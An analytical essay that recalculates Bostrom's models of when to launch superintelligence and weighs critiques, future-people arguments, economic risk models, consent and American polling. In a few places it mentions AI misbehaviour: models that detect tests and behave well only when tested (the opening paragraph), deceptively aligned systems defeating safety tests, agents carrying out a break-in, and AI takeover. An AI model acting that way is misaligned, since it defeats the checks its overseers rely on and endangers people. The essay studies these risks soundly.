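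Someone who thinks current systems are irrelevant should name the ability that would make a superintelligence different. One candidate is the ability to tell reliably whether a situation is a test. Researchers could watch for models to acquire it and check whether their behaviour then changed. Today's results would deserve more trust if these models behaved equally well in tests and in real use, but if they behaved well only in tests, developers would have to discount much of the good behaviour they had recorded.

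## How long people alive today should be willing to wait

Nobody yet knows how dangerous a superintelligence would be, but we can work out how long people should wait for any given level of danger. Bostrom tries to do this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper that compares building one to risky surgery. He asks which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life, and he leaves out the loss of future generations. Most of his formulas can be recalculated by hand with a calculator, and doing so shows that some of his conclusions are much more robust than others.

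### Launching now or never

The first model offers only two options, about 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence or about 1,400 after a successful launch. Bostrom gets the 1,400 by dividing one by 0.0007, the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

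This holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

The limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve people's lives. Suppose it cured many diseases but didn't stop ageing, adding only 20 years. People would then be choosing between 40 years for certain and a chance of 60, and the limit would fall to 33 percent. If all 60 of those years were also twice as good as present ones, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

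The 97 percent figure is easy to misread because it compares launching now with never launching, not with launching later.

### Waiting while the risk falls

In the second model, safety research lowers the risk over time, and people can choose when to launch. The model has three main quantities:

- *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
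- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *k* is the rate at which the risk falls, as a proportion of whatever risk remains.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and *k* is 0.10. Waiting another year lowers the risk by about five percentage points. Each point is worth 14 years of expected life (1 percent of 1,400), so the gain is 70 years, plus the year lived while waiting. But each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch and losing the 700 expected years it offers at a 50 percent risk. The expected loss is 17.5 years, so waiting is clearly better.

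The advantage shrinks as the risk falls. Each further year removes less risk, and people who die waiting miss a better chance. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk reaches

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

With these numbers, that risk is 19.4 percent. At that level, waiting one more year would gain 27.2 years through greater safety plus one year of ordinary life, which equals the 28.2 years it would lose. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 9.5 years to fall to 19.4 percent. Bostrom derives the same formula by calculus in his Appendix A.

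If *k* is 0.5, the stopping point is 4.6 percent and the wait is about 4.8 years. If *k* is 0.01, the stopping point is 69 percent, so people facing a 50 percent risk should launch at once. (His tables instead give the share of the risk that research removes in a full year. Removing half of it corresponds to a *k* of 0.69, for which the wait is 3.9 years.)

The formula also gives the cost of missing the best date. These are the results for an initial risk of 50 percent and a *k* of 0.10:

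| Launch after | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 50 percent | 700 |
| 5 years | 30 percent | 866 |
| 9.5 years | 19 percent | 899 |
| 15 years | 11 percent | 867 |
| 20 years | 7 percent | 807 |
| 30 years | 2.5 percent | 666 |

The date that maximizes life expectancy therefore carries a 19 percent chance of extinction. Waiting until year 20 would cut that chance to 7 percent and reduce life expectancy by a tenth. Anyone who cares even moderately about something besides how long existing people live, such as whether humanity has a future, would probably make that trade.

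Bostrom's timing model assumes a lifespan of 1,400 years after a launch, but a longer one would barely change the recommended wait. Even if people lived forever, the wait in the main example would fall only from 9.5 years to 9.2, because once the lifespan is very long, extending it raises the value of safety and the value of speed by almost the same proportion. A reader in the online discussion of the paper called 1,400 years arbitrary and said that a million would have made immediate launch the answer in all but extreme cases, which is wrong for this model.

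The best wait depends more on whether superintelligence would stop ageing than on whether people would then live for one thousand years or ten thousand. If life expectancy after a launch were only 60 years, the best wait would be about 20 years. A slow rollout makes surprisingly little difference. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive after the launch, the best wait would be 9.6 years.

### Why very fast and very slow research both favour an early launch

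A long wait makes sense when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, fast enough to reduce the risk substantially but slow enough that this takes years. If research makes almost no progress, more people die during the wait and the launch becomes little safer. If research is extremely fast, the risk soon falls so low that waiting longer adds little safety.

If the initial risk is 50 percent, the longest justified wait is about 9.6 years, when *k*, the speed of research, is about 0.08. If *k* is below about 0.024, people shouldn't wait at all. If research removed 99 percent of the risk each year, they should wait just under a year.

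In this model, waiting several decades is best only if disaster is nearly certain and research is slow. If research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, the best wait is about 31 years at an initial risk of 95 percent and 35 years at 99 percent. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years for the first case, an error that a reader found after recoding the model.) Yudkowsky and Soares might accept both assumptions, but most researchers in the surveys think disaster is much less likely.

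If research achieves nothing, the model implies that people should launch superintelligence immediately even at a risk of 95 percent, because a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 expected years and they have only 40 otherwise. Few people would take that gamble, which is a reason to doubt that they value their lives simply by adding up the years.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

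Bostrom therefore changes the model's assumptions about what people value. He first applies a discount rate of 3 percent, so that a year of life counts for less the further off it is. The discount represents caring less about later years, and is separate from the chance of dying before reaching them, which the model already includes.

Discounting future years reduces the value of the long life that superintelligence could bring far more than the value of an ordinary lifespan. At a 3 percent annual rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The discount rate also appears with *m*<sub>0</sub> and *k* in the denominator of the formula for waiting, so people should wait for a lower risk before launching. If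 the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes 1 percent of it each year, discounting changes the best decision from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

The better life would be after a launch, the less time people should be willing to wait, because they lose more by delaying. But even an infinitely good life wouldn't always justify launching immediately. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should still wait about three and a half years, because they would miss that life entirely if they died in a failed launch. When the improvement is large, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

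The last change adds caution about gambles. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, although they would live just as long on average as if they declined. Bostrom models this caution by making each extra year worth less than the one before, using a curve that health economists have fitted to how people value length of life. The curve implies only mild caution, since someone who followed it would risk immediate death to double the discounted value of their remaining life if the chance of winning was above 60 percent. Many people would surely want better odds, so the model probably understates how long they would wait.

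The table shows the best wait when research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

| What people value | Initial risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Years of life, discounted | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounted, with life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
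| Discounted, with life ten times as good after launch | None | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Discounted, twice as good, with caution about gambles | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The first column is the best evidence in the paper for opponents of delay. The median researcher in one survey put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 5 percent, and at that level no version of the model in the table favours waiting. But if faster research halved the risk each year, people who counted all years equally should wait about seven months at an initial risk of 5 percent and 2.6 years at 20 percent. Amodei's extra "year or two" would then be reasonable even for someone who cared only about people now alive.

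### Reaching AGI first and pausing afterwards

These calculations assume that companies could launch AGI today and that safety research is equally productive every year. Bostrom's next model, which is the basis for his advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause, has two stages. In the first, before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, during the pause, they can study the AGI itself and use it in their research.

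He expects safety work to progress very quickly at the start of this second stage and then slow down. In one version, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. If AGI already existed, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent.

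These pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops. The advice to pause for months or a few years therefore comes largely from the assumed schedule of progress. Bostrom gives plausible reasons for the schedule's shape, but he has no measurements to support its numbers. Much of the danger would also remain after the pause, since 1.3 years would only reduce a 50 percent risk to 26 percent.

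The model can also show when companies should hurry towards AGI. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and research would remove 5 percent of the risk each year until then. At an initial risk of 50 percent, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and launch it after a pause of 1.3 years, which is 3.7 years before the normal arrival date. At 80 percent, hurrying no longer helps, and the launch should come 2.2 years after the normal arrival date.

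Gan reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a model of pacing, in which the best time to pause was usually at the beginning. In that model, the hazard builds up while companies improve and operate their AI systems, whereas in Bostrom's model AI can wipe out humanity only at launch. A company in Bostrom's model can therefore keep a finished AGI for a year and experiment on it without any risk of extinction.

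The Hugging Face break-in makes that assumption hard to accept, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. A more capable system might do much more damage during a pause meant for making it safe. If so, some safety work would have to come before AGI, even though researchers might learn faster once AGI exists.

### What safety tests add

A fixed waiting time makes little sense if people can learn how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's model of testing, the risk that AGI would kill everyone when it first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and nobody knows which. Research lowers this risk, and a new test takes place each time it has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at the time, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five.

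By the time of the first test, the seven possibilities for the risk average 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. People can launch early after several passes or wait longer after several failures.

Tests can lengthen the wait or make the launch riskier. In one of the eight scenarios, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to just over five and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6 percent. In another, they shorten the average wait by about two years but raise the risk from 15.4 percent to 16.9 percent. People alive today still do better on average in both scenarios, because they avoid some long waits for systems that were already fairly safe.

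But these are honest tests, which a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail. That would no longer hold if systems were deceptively aligned. People would then launch earlier because of tests that gave them little information, unless they allowed for the possibility of deception.

### An ageing population

The death rate before launch is the model's weakest number. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by dividing one by the 40 years people have left on average. But about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, which is 0.76 percent. At that rate, with a *k* of 0.10, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent. Starting from 50 percent, this would take between 20 and 21 years, more than twice as long as with the 2.5 percent rate.

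The lower rate can't be right for the whole period either, because people would then live another 132 years on average. Most people now alive are young enough that few of them will die in the next several years, and their death rate then climbs as they age. A constant 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths near the beginning, and those early deaths make a short delay look harmful.

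Bostrom's appendices don't correct for this. Appendix F lets the death rate change once, when AGI becomes available, to represent a medical breakthrough or a more dangerous world. The rate is otherwise constant and the same for everyone.

A rough correction is to start the death rate at 0.76 percent and let it grow by about 3.7 percent a year, so that it reaches about 1.6 percent after 20 years. This keeps average remaining life at 40 years. The earlier comparison between launching and waiting still works if the death rate at each moment replaces *m*<sub>0</sub>. For an initial risk of 50 percent and a *k* of 0.10, the best wait is now about 15 years, and the risk at launch is 11 percent. For an initial risk of 20 percent, the best wait is about eight years, compared with only a few months under a constant rate. For an initial risk of 5 percent, launching at once is still best.

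So this correction doesn't weaken an opponent's argument against delay if they put the risk at 5 percent, but it makes the argument much weaker if they put the risk at 20 percent and rely on Bostrom's figures.

Those 15 years are the best wait for people alive at the start, but well over a billion children would be born during them. A government that repeated the calculation each year for everyone then alive would keep finding a population with many young people and a low death rate. If that rate stayed near 0.76 percent, the government would launch only when the risk reached about 6 percent, after roughly 20 years. The best wait for existing people therefore depends on whether the group is fixed at the start or updated each year.

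### The old, the ill and the poor

People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. In the model, that person loses almost nothing by waiting during the next few years, so nearly any improvement in safety justifies the wait. An 80-year-old with, say, a 6 percent chance of dying each year should accept a launch once the risk falls to 37 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent and *k* was 0.10, that would take three years.

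Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that it usually favours an earlier launch. People who are old or ill may not survive a long wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average because their lives are shorter.

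The argument about poverty assumes that poor people would get the new treatments. If rich countries got them decades earlier, a quick launch would expose everyone to the same danger while giving the first benefits to people who were already well off. Bostrom mentions that the country leading AI development might gain more than others but doesn't examine this in his paper.

Age is harder still, because it isn't obvious who is worse off. An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a child but has already had many more. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. Treatment would let either of them live to 50, but there is only one dose. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old just for having lived less. He thinks it more plausible to compare their whole lifespans, which are the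 same.

He also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. This would favour a significantly longer wait, since a failed launch would take from the young years that the old have already had. He replies that people undervalue late years because those years now often bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. As evidence that old people want to go on living, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

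The study shows that many old people value their time highly, but not that they would risk it. Patients who won't give up two months of a year to spend the other ten in excellent health might also refuse a launch with a 37 percent chance of killing them that day.

### A 97 percent chance of death and the death of 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader discussing the paper pointed out that, in the launch-now-or-never model, a 97 percent chance that everybody dies therefore has the same value as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, so the model must be leaving out something important.

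Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, not that such a risk was acceptable. His later models include some of the factors it omits. He also thought there might be moral reasons to distinguish letting a technology develop from holding a lottery in which somebody kills people, even if the expected numbers were the same. Some people also object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and killing 97 percent of people would leave a few with enormously long lives and the rest with nothing.

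These replies explain why the two plans may differ, but they don't make the gamble on everyone's life any better. The later models have the same feature in a milder form, because they also add up the prospects of separate people. For example, if the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of it each year, the best time to launch under the simple timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. Anyone who would refuse to kill about a third of humanity to benefit the rest needs a reason to accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the future of humanity also matters, the gamble is worse than killing a third, because it might leave nobody to rebuild.

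Consent could be part of such a reason. A patient may accept a one-in-three chance of dying in an operation, but nobody may kill one patient to save two others. However, this defence applies only if the people at risk have agreed to take that risk.

The models also treat death as the worst result of a failed launch. Another reader thought that a small group might gain control of a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose failure would be as bad for people as 1,400 good years would be good. Launching now would then be better than never launching only if the chance of failure were below 49 percent, instead of 97 percent. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than his figures for extinction imply. His formulas include neither possibility, and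 nobody has good evidence about which is more likely.

### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

Häggström had counted Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views on AI, and the paper angered him. He accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed while leaving himself able to say that he only explored one moral view. Häggström thinks a philosopher is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, especially when the one he puts off, about humanity's whole future, might come too late to matter.

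Häggström's other main complaint is that the models measure how long and how well people live, and largely leave out what they want. He imagines asking an ordinary person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects most people to find even 1 percent outrageous. He calls it paternalism to reply that they haven't thought it through and would benefit from the gamble anyway, and he would not impose a 95 percent risk of death on people for their own good. He cites no survey, so the 1 percent is a guess, but his point doesn't depend on it, because a person can understand the arithmetic and still refuse.

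Bostrom replied to several similar complaints from other readers by saying he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He compared this view to one group in a "moral parliament", in which different moral theories have seats and none decides everything alone. On this account, working out what one theory implies is useful even to someone who gives other theories more weight.

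That is a fair description of the formulas, and the paper's abstract mentions the restriction to existing people. But some of its most quotable sentences don't include that restriction. For example, Bostrom writes that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. A politician who read only the conclusion could easily take it as general advice.

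Bostrom says that concern for others doesn't clearly favour delay. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents, and he thinks the two might roughly cancel out. This covers affection between people who are alive now, but not a person's wish for their family, their country or humanity to continue after their own death. That wish should count even on his chosen view, because the person who holds it already exists.

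Some readers asked why Bostrom had ignored cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, far fewer lives would be lost by waiting. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods were good enough, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that progress in preserving people would justify a longer wait. If people could somehow become safe from both ordinary death and the collapse of civilisation, he wrote, a much slower and more cautious pace would be better even if only existing people counted.

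## Whether future people and public consent change the answer

The calculations for people alive today leave out everyone who might be born if humanity survives. On an impersonal view, the welfare of these future people counts too. Bostrom worked out the implications in *Astronomical Waste*, 23 years before he published his timing models. The paper is about technology in general, but its argument applies to superintelligence with little change.

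### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom first estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If people eventually settled all of it and each star supported ten billion of them, 10<sup>23</sup> people could be alive at once. Every second of delay would then mean that more than ten trillion people never lived. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be far greater, about 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century.

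This is a weaker reason to hurry than it looks, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay loses a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth at least as much as reaching the stars 10 million years sooner.

The number of lives per second doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally. Someone who finds the idea of settling galaxies absurd can therefore still accept the reasoning. If people stayed on Earth in today's numbers for another million years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10,000 years. That figure would fall to ten years if the future lasted only a thousand.

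A more important assumption is that a good life counts the same whenever somebody lives it. If each year's welfare instead counted 1 percent less than the previous year's, a one-year delay would take about 1 percent off the value of the whole future, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify only about a year's delay. Economists often discount the future this way, though many philosophers see no reason why when a person is born should affect how much they matter.

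### What a long wait has to achieve

On the impersonal view, then, the time lost in a 20-year wait hardly matters. The serious danger is that humanity might destroy itself in some other way before the wait is over. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the total risk from AI and everything else.

Binder worked out the condition in 2021, and Gan uses a version of it in the model of pacing. Let *r* be the chance that launching a superintelligence would cause extinction, and *b* the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If a successful launch would end those other dangers, humanity should keep waiting as long as

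(yearly fall in *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*) > *b*

Suppose *r* is 10 percent, research removes a tenth of it each year, and *b* is 0.1 percent, Carlsmith's figure. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 90 to 91 percent, a proportional gain of 1.1 percent, which is far more than the 0.1 percent lost to other dangers. Once *r* has fallen to 1 percent, another year raises the chance only from 99 to 99.1 percent. That gain roughly equals the loss to other dangers, so waiting no longer helps.

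This formula is nearly the same as the one in Bostrom's timing model, but it uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction instead of a person's yearly chance of death. Because the chance of extinction is much smaller, the waits are much longer. The table assumes that research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

| What counts | Initial risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
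|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today, in Bostrom's simple model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Humanity's survival, with other dangers at 0.1 percent a year | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years | 42 years |
| Humanity's survival, with other dangers at 1 percent a year | None | 8 years | 17 years | 21 years |

The middle row gives the strongest argument for postponing superintelligence for decades, because it holds even for someone who thinks extinction unlikely. But it depends on safety research continuing to work throughout, and on other dangers staying small. If engineered diseases or worsening relations between nuclear powers raised *b* to 1 percent a year, someone who put the risk from AI at 5 percent would have no reason to wait. If *b* grew during the wait, people would have to stop waiting sooner than planned.

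Countries may also disagree about when to stop postponing. A government that feared nuclear attack might put the yearly risk to its own survival at 1 percent, and would then launch once *r* fell to about 9 percent. For humanity as a whole, with *b* at 0.1 percent, the right level of *r* for a launch is about 1 percent. Publishing a new safety method could therefore make extinction more likely if the method lowered *r* enough for such a government to launch, but not to the level that is right for humanity.

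If dangers other than superintelligence never go away, they will eventually end humanity, so any launch with some chance of success is better than waiting forever. The impersonal view is therefore an argument for a long wait and against a permanent ban, at least for anyone who thinks that only superintelligence could make the world safe.

### Objections to counting possible people

People who hold a person-affecting view often start from the thought that failing to create someone harms nobody. A couple who decide not to have a child, for example, have not wronged the child they could have had.

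The usual reply draws on what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and the waste poisons people 200 years later. The policy also changed which couples met and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. None of them can say the policy made them worse off. Yet most people think the government did wrong, so it seems we can have duties to future people whoever they turn out to be.

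The puzzle shows that we should care how well future people live, but not that we should want there to be more of them. Someone can believe that we owe good lives to whoever is born without believing that we have a duty to bring people into existence. This middle position still favours a longer wait than Bostrom's simple model, because it counts the children who will be born during the wait.

A person who isn't sure which view is right could give each some weight. If they multiplied each view's stakes by its probability of being right, the impersonal view would determine the answer because its stakes are so large. Bostrom's moral parliament avoids this by giving each view a limited share of the votes. Even a modest share for future people would lengthen the wait, because existing people lose little at first by waiting somewhat past the date that is best for them.

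The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people count but doubts that reducing risk now has astronomical value. High continuing risk makes the future shorter, so there is less to save, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*. Suppose humanity faced a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century. It could expect to survive 4 more centuries (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Cutting the risk to 19 percent in this century alone would raise that to 4.05 centuries, a gain of five years rather than 10 million.

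Counting future people greatly raises the estimated value of preventing extinction now only if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer. This assumption is called the time of perils hypothesis. Supporters of delay who expect a well-aligned superintelligence to protect humanity already believe something like this. Those who want a permanent ban on superintelligence need another reason to expect the danger to pass.

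### Whether AI successors would be a loss

Some opponents of delay argue that the impersonal view doesn't favour caution about AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a great civilisation of minds whose lives were as good as ours. If welfare counts equally whoever has it, they argue, then preferring a human future to an AI one is a prejudice in favour of our own species. They add that every generation dies and gives way to another anyway. They can still regard the killing of 8 billion people as a moral disaster, but they think the choice should then depend on what is good for people now alive.

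One reply is that such an AI might not be conscious, in which case its civilisation would contain no welfare. It might also fill the galaxy with suffering or with things that have no value. Defenders of the argument answer that nobody knows any of this, and that human descendants might turn out badly too. That is fair, but the case for caution disappears only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. If an AI future were worth half as much as a human one, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point would still justify 5 million years of delay. The figure falls to ten years only if the two differ in value by one part in a million.

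If AI lives were likely to be better than human ones, the same reasoning would recommend letting AI replace people, which hardly anyone who makes the argument would accept. So the argument may count more against adding up welfare in this way than against delay. Waiting also keeps both futures possible, because people who stay in control can still create AI successors later, once they know whether such minds are conscious and what they want. People could not reverse an AI takeover.

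### How much risk economists would trade for growth

Economists usually ask what risk is worth taking for higher living standards. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI would raise annual growth from 2 percent to 10 percent but might kill everyone on the day people started to use it. He calculates the highest risk at which using it would be better than never using it.

The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds as much to their welfare as the doubling before. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, a quarter as much. These are the highest acceptable risks:

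| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can make people only so much better off. In the model, the benefit of longer life has no such limit. If AI halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, they would accept a risk of more than one in four. Andreessen's argument from growth is therefore much weaker than Bostrom's argument from ageing, unless growth also extends lives.

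Jones starts with the value of a year of life in the United States, which is about $250,000, judging by how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Average consumption there is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. The ratio is lower in poor countries, so the model implies that poor people should accept more risk for the sake of growth than rich people should.

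In a simpler version of the model, AI is dangerous for as long as people use it. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year and γ is 1, society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, society should never start. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", and experts disagree by much more than the difference between them.

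When Jones gives future generations more weight by discounting the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 0.9 percent with γ at 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. This is because every later generation would live longer too and, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed, the population would keep growing faster.

This need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones compares having AI now with never having it. Never building AI would deprive all later generations of longer lives, whereas a 20-year wait would deprive only the people who lived during those 20 years. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk is still falling and apply his limits once it can fall no further. Like Bostrom's models, his model treats a chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of the same share of the population,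 and he adds that people who think extinction is worse might accept less risk than the limits in his table.

### When going faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that halting technological progress is not necessarily safe, because if the world already has dangerous technologies, every year spent at the present level of technology adds risk. They give the example of a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The yearly danger might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, they would not survive.

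Wealth could also help reduce the risk. As people grow richer, they value extra purchases less and staying alive more, so they will spend more on safety. Risk could then rise for a while and later fall, as pollution has in some countries. Thorstad criticised an early version of this idea for tying the danger to consumption, when new technology seems the more likely source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model, in which technology itself adds to the danger, withstands this criticism.

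The benefit of speed is modest in their own example. Humanity starts with a 65 percent chance of long-term survival and a yearly risk of 0.1 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year standstill at that yearly risk lowers it by about the same amount. If researchers used the ten years to cut the risk from AI from 10 percent to 8 percent, the gain would be larger than the loss from the standstill.

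In the model, all technologies also speed up or slow down together. Postponing superintelligence would delay only one of them, while work on vaccines, clean energy and disease monitoring continued. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that holding back some technologies while others advance may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

Their result is also less clear for step hazard, the danger from developing a technology. If this danger depends only on the size of each advance, as Gan assumes, going faster leaves the total unchanged. But if doubling the speed quadrupled the danger per month, because there was less time for checks, the total would double even though development took half as many months. Amodei's case for pacing assumes something like this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that faster growth makes development riskier under such conditions. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes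 the passage from the newer version of the paper.

The newer version, from December 2025, concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping technological growth altogether, but a poor one against postponing only superintelligence, unless superintelligence is the main thing that would remove the other dangers.

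### Who may accept the risk

All these calculations treat humanity as one person choosing for itself. In practice, a few companies would choose for everyone. If a company believed that its next system had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and built it anyway, it would be risking the lives of billions of people who had no say in the decision.

People impose some risks on one another without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aircraft fly over houses. We tolerate this because each risk is tiny, most people share the benefits, and voters can remove the governments that set the rules. A 5 percent chance of death for everyone on Earth would be far larger, and no government answers to everyone who would bear that risk.

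Opponents of delay reply that people would also die because of a delay they never agreed to. An 80-year-old who might have lived to see a treatment for ageing has not consented to a 20-year postponement. This is a serious objection to any rule that gives each person a veto, because some people would veto the launch and others the delay, and a rule that forbids both can't guide a decision. Anyone who argues from consent therefore has to explain why waiting should be the default.

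One possible reason to postpone building a superintelligence is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. This argument works well for a company that decides not to build one, but less well for a government that forbids others to build one, because stopping a rescuer is worse than failing to help.

Drug regulation is a better guide. Regulators keep untested medicines off the market even though some patients die waiting, and most people accept this. Regulators sometimes make exceptions for dying patients who want to try one, because those patients risk only their own lives, but nobody could launch a superintelligence that put only volunteers at risk. If the public chose to wait, it could also change its mind the following year, but nobody could undo a launch that went wrong.

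These reasons support waiting while the risk is large or unknown, but not for a fixed number of decades. Regulators do eventually approve drugs, without requiring unanimous agreement or zero risk. If the evidence showed that a launch was about as safe as things people already tolerate, and representative governments had agreed to it, the objection based on consent would be much weaker.

It is unclear which governments would have to agree. The US Congress can't consent on behalf of Nigerians. The October 2025 statement calls for "strong public buy-in" but doesn't specify whose, or how to measure it. Future people can't agree to anything, so the argument from consent applies only to people now alive.

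### What Americans have told pollsters

The figure that campaigners cite most comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The survey described "superhuman AI" to participants as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks the figure down: 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34 percent thought developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe.

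Together these make up the 64 percent who want no superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, if ever. The Future of Life Institute published the poll alongside its call for a ban, so it had an interest in the result. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, but it also included the claim that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some participants.

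Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights that only 5 percent of respondents wanted development as quickly as possible. In Hardin's press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because Bryson Gillette counted 16 percent who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI at a normal business pace or faster, and another 16 percent whose views were ambiguous.

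Fifty-eight percent of participants called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66 percent called possible extinction a good reason not to. Some answers were inconsistent. Among people who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some must have supported both.

Polls from 2026 suggest that the caution has lasted:

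- In February, 63 percent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace about right and 2 percent thought it too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report similar figures of 64, 27 and 8 percent from a poll published on 8 October. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half thought the same of competing with China.
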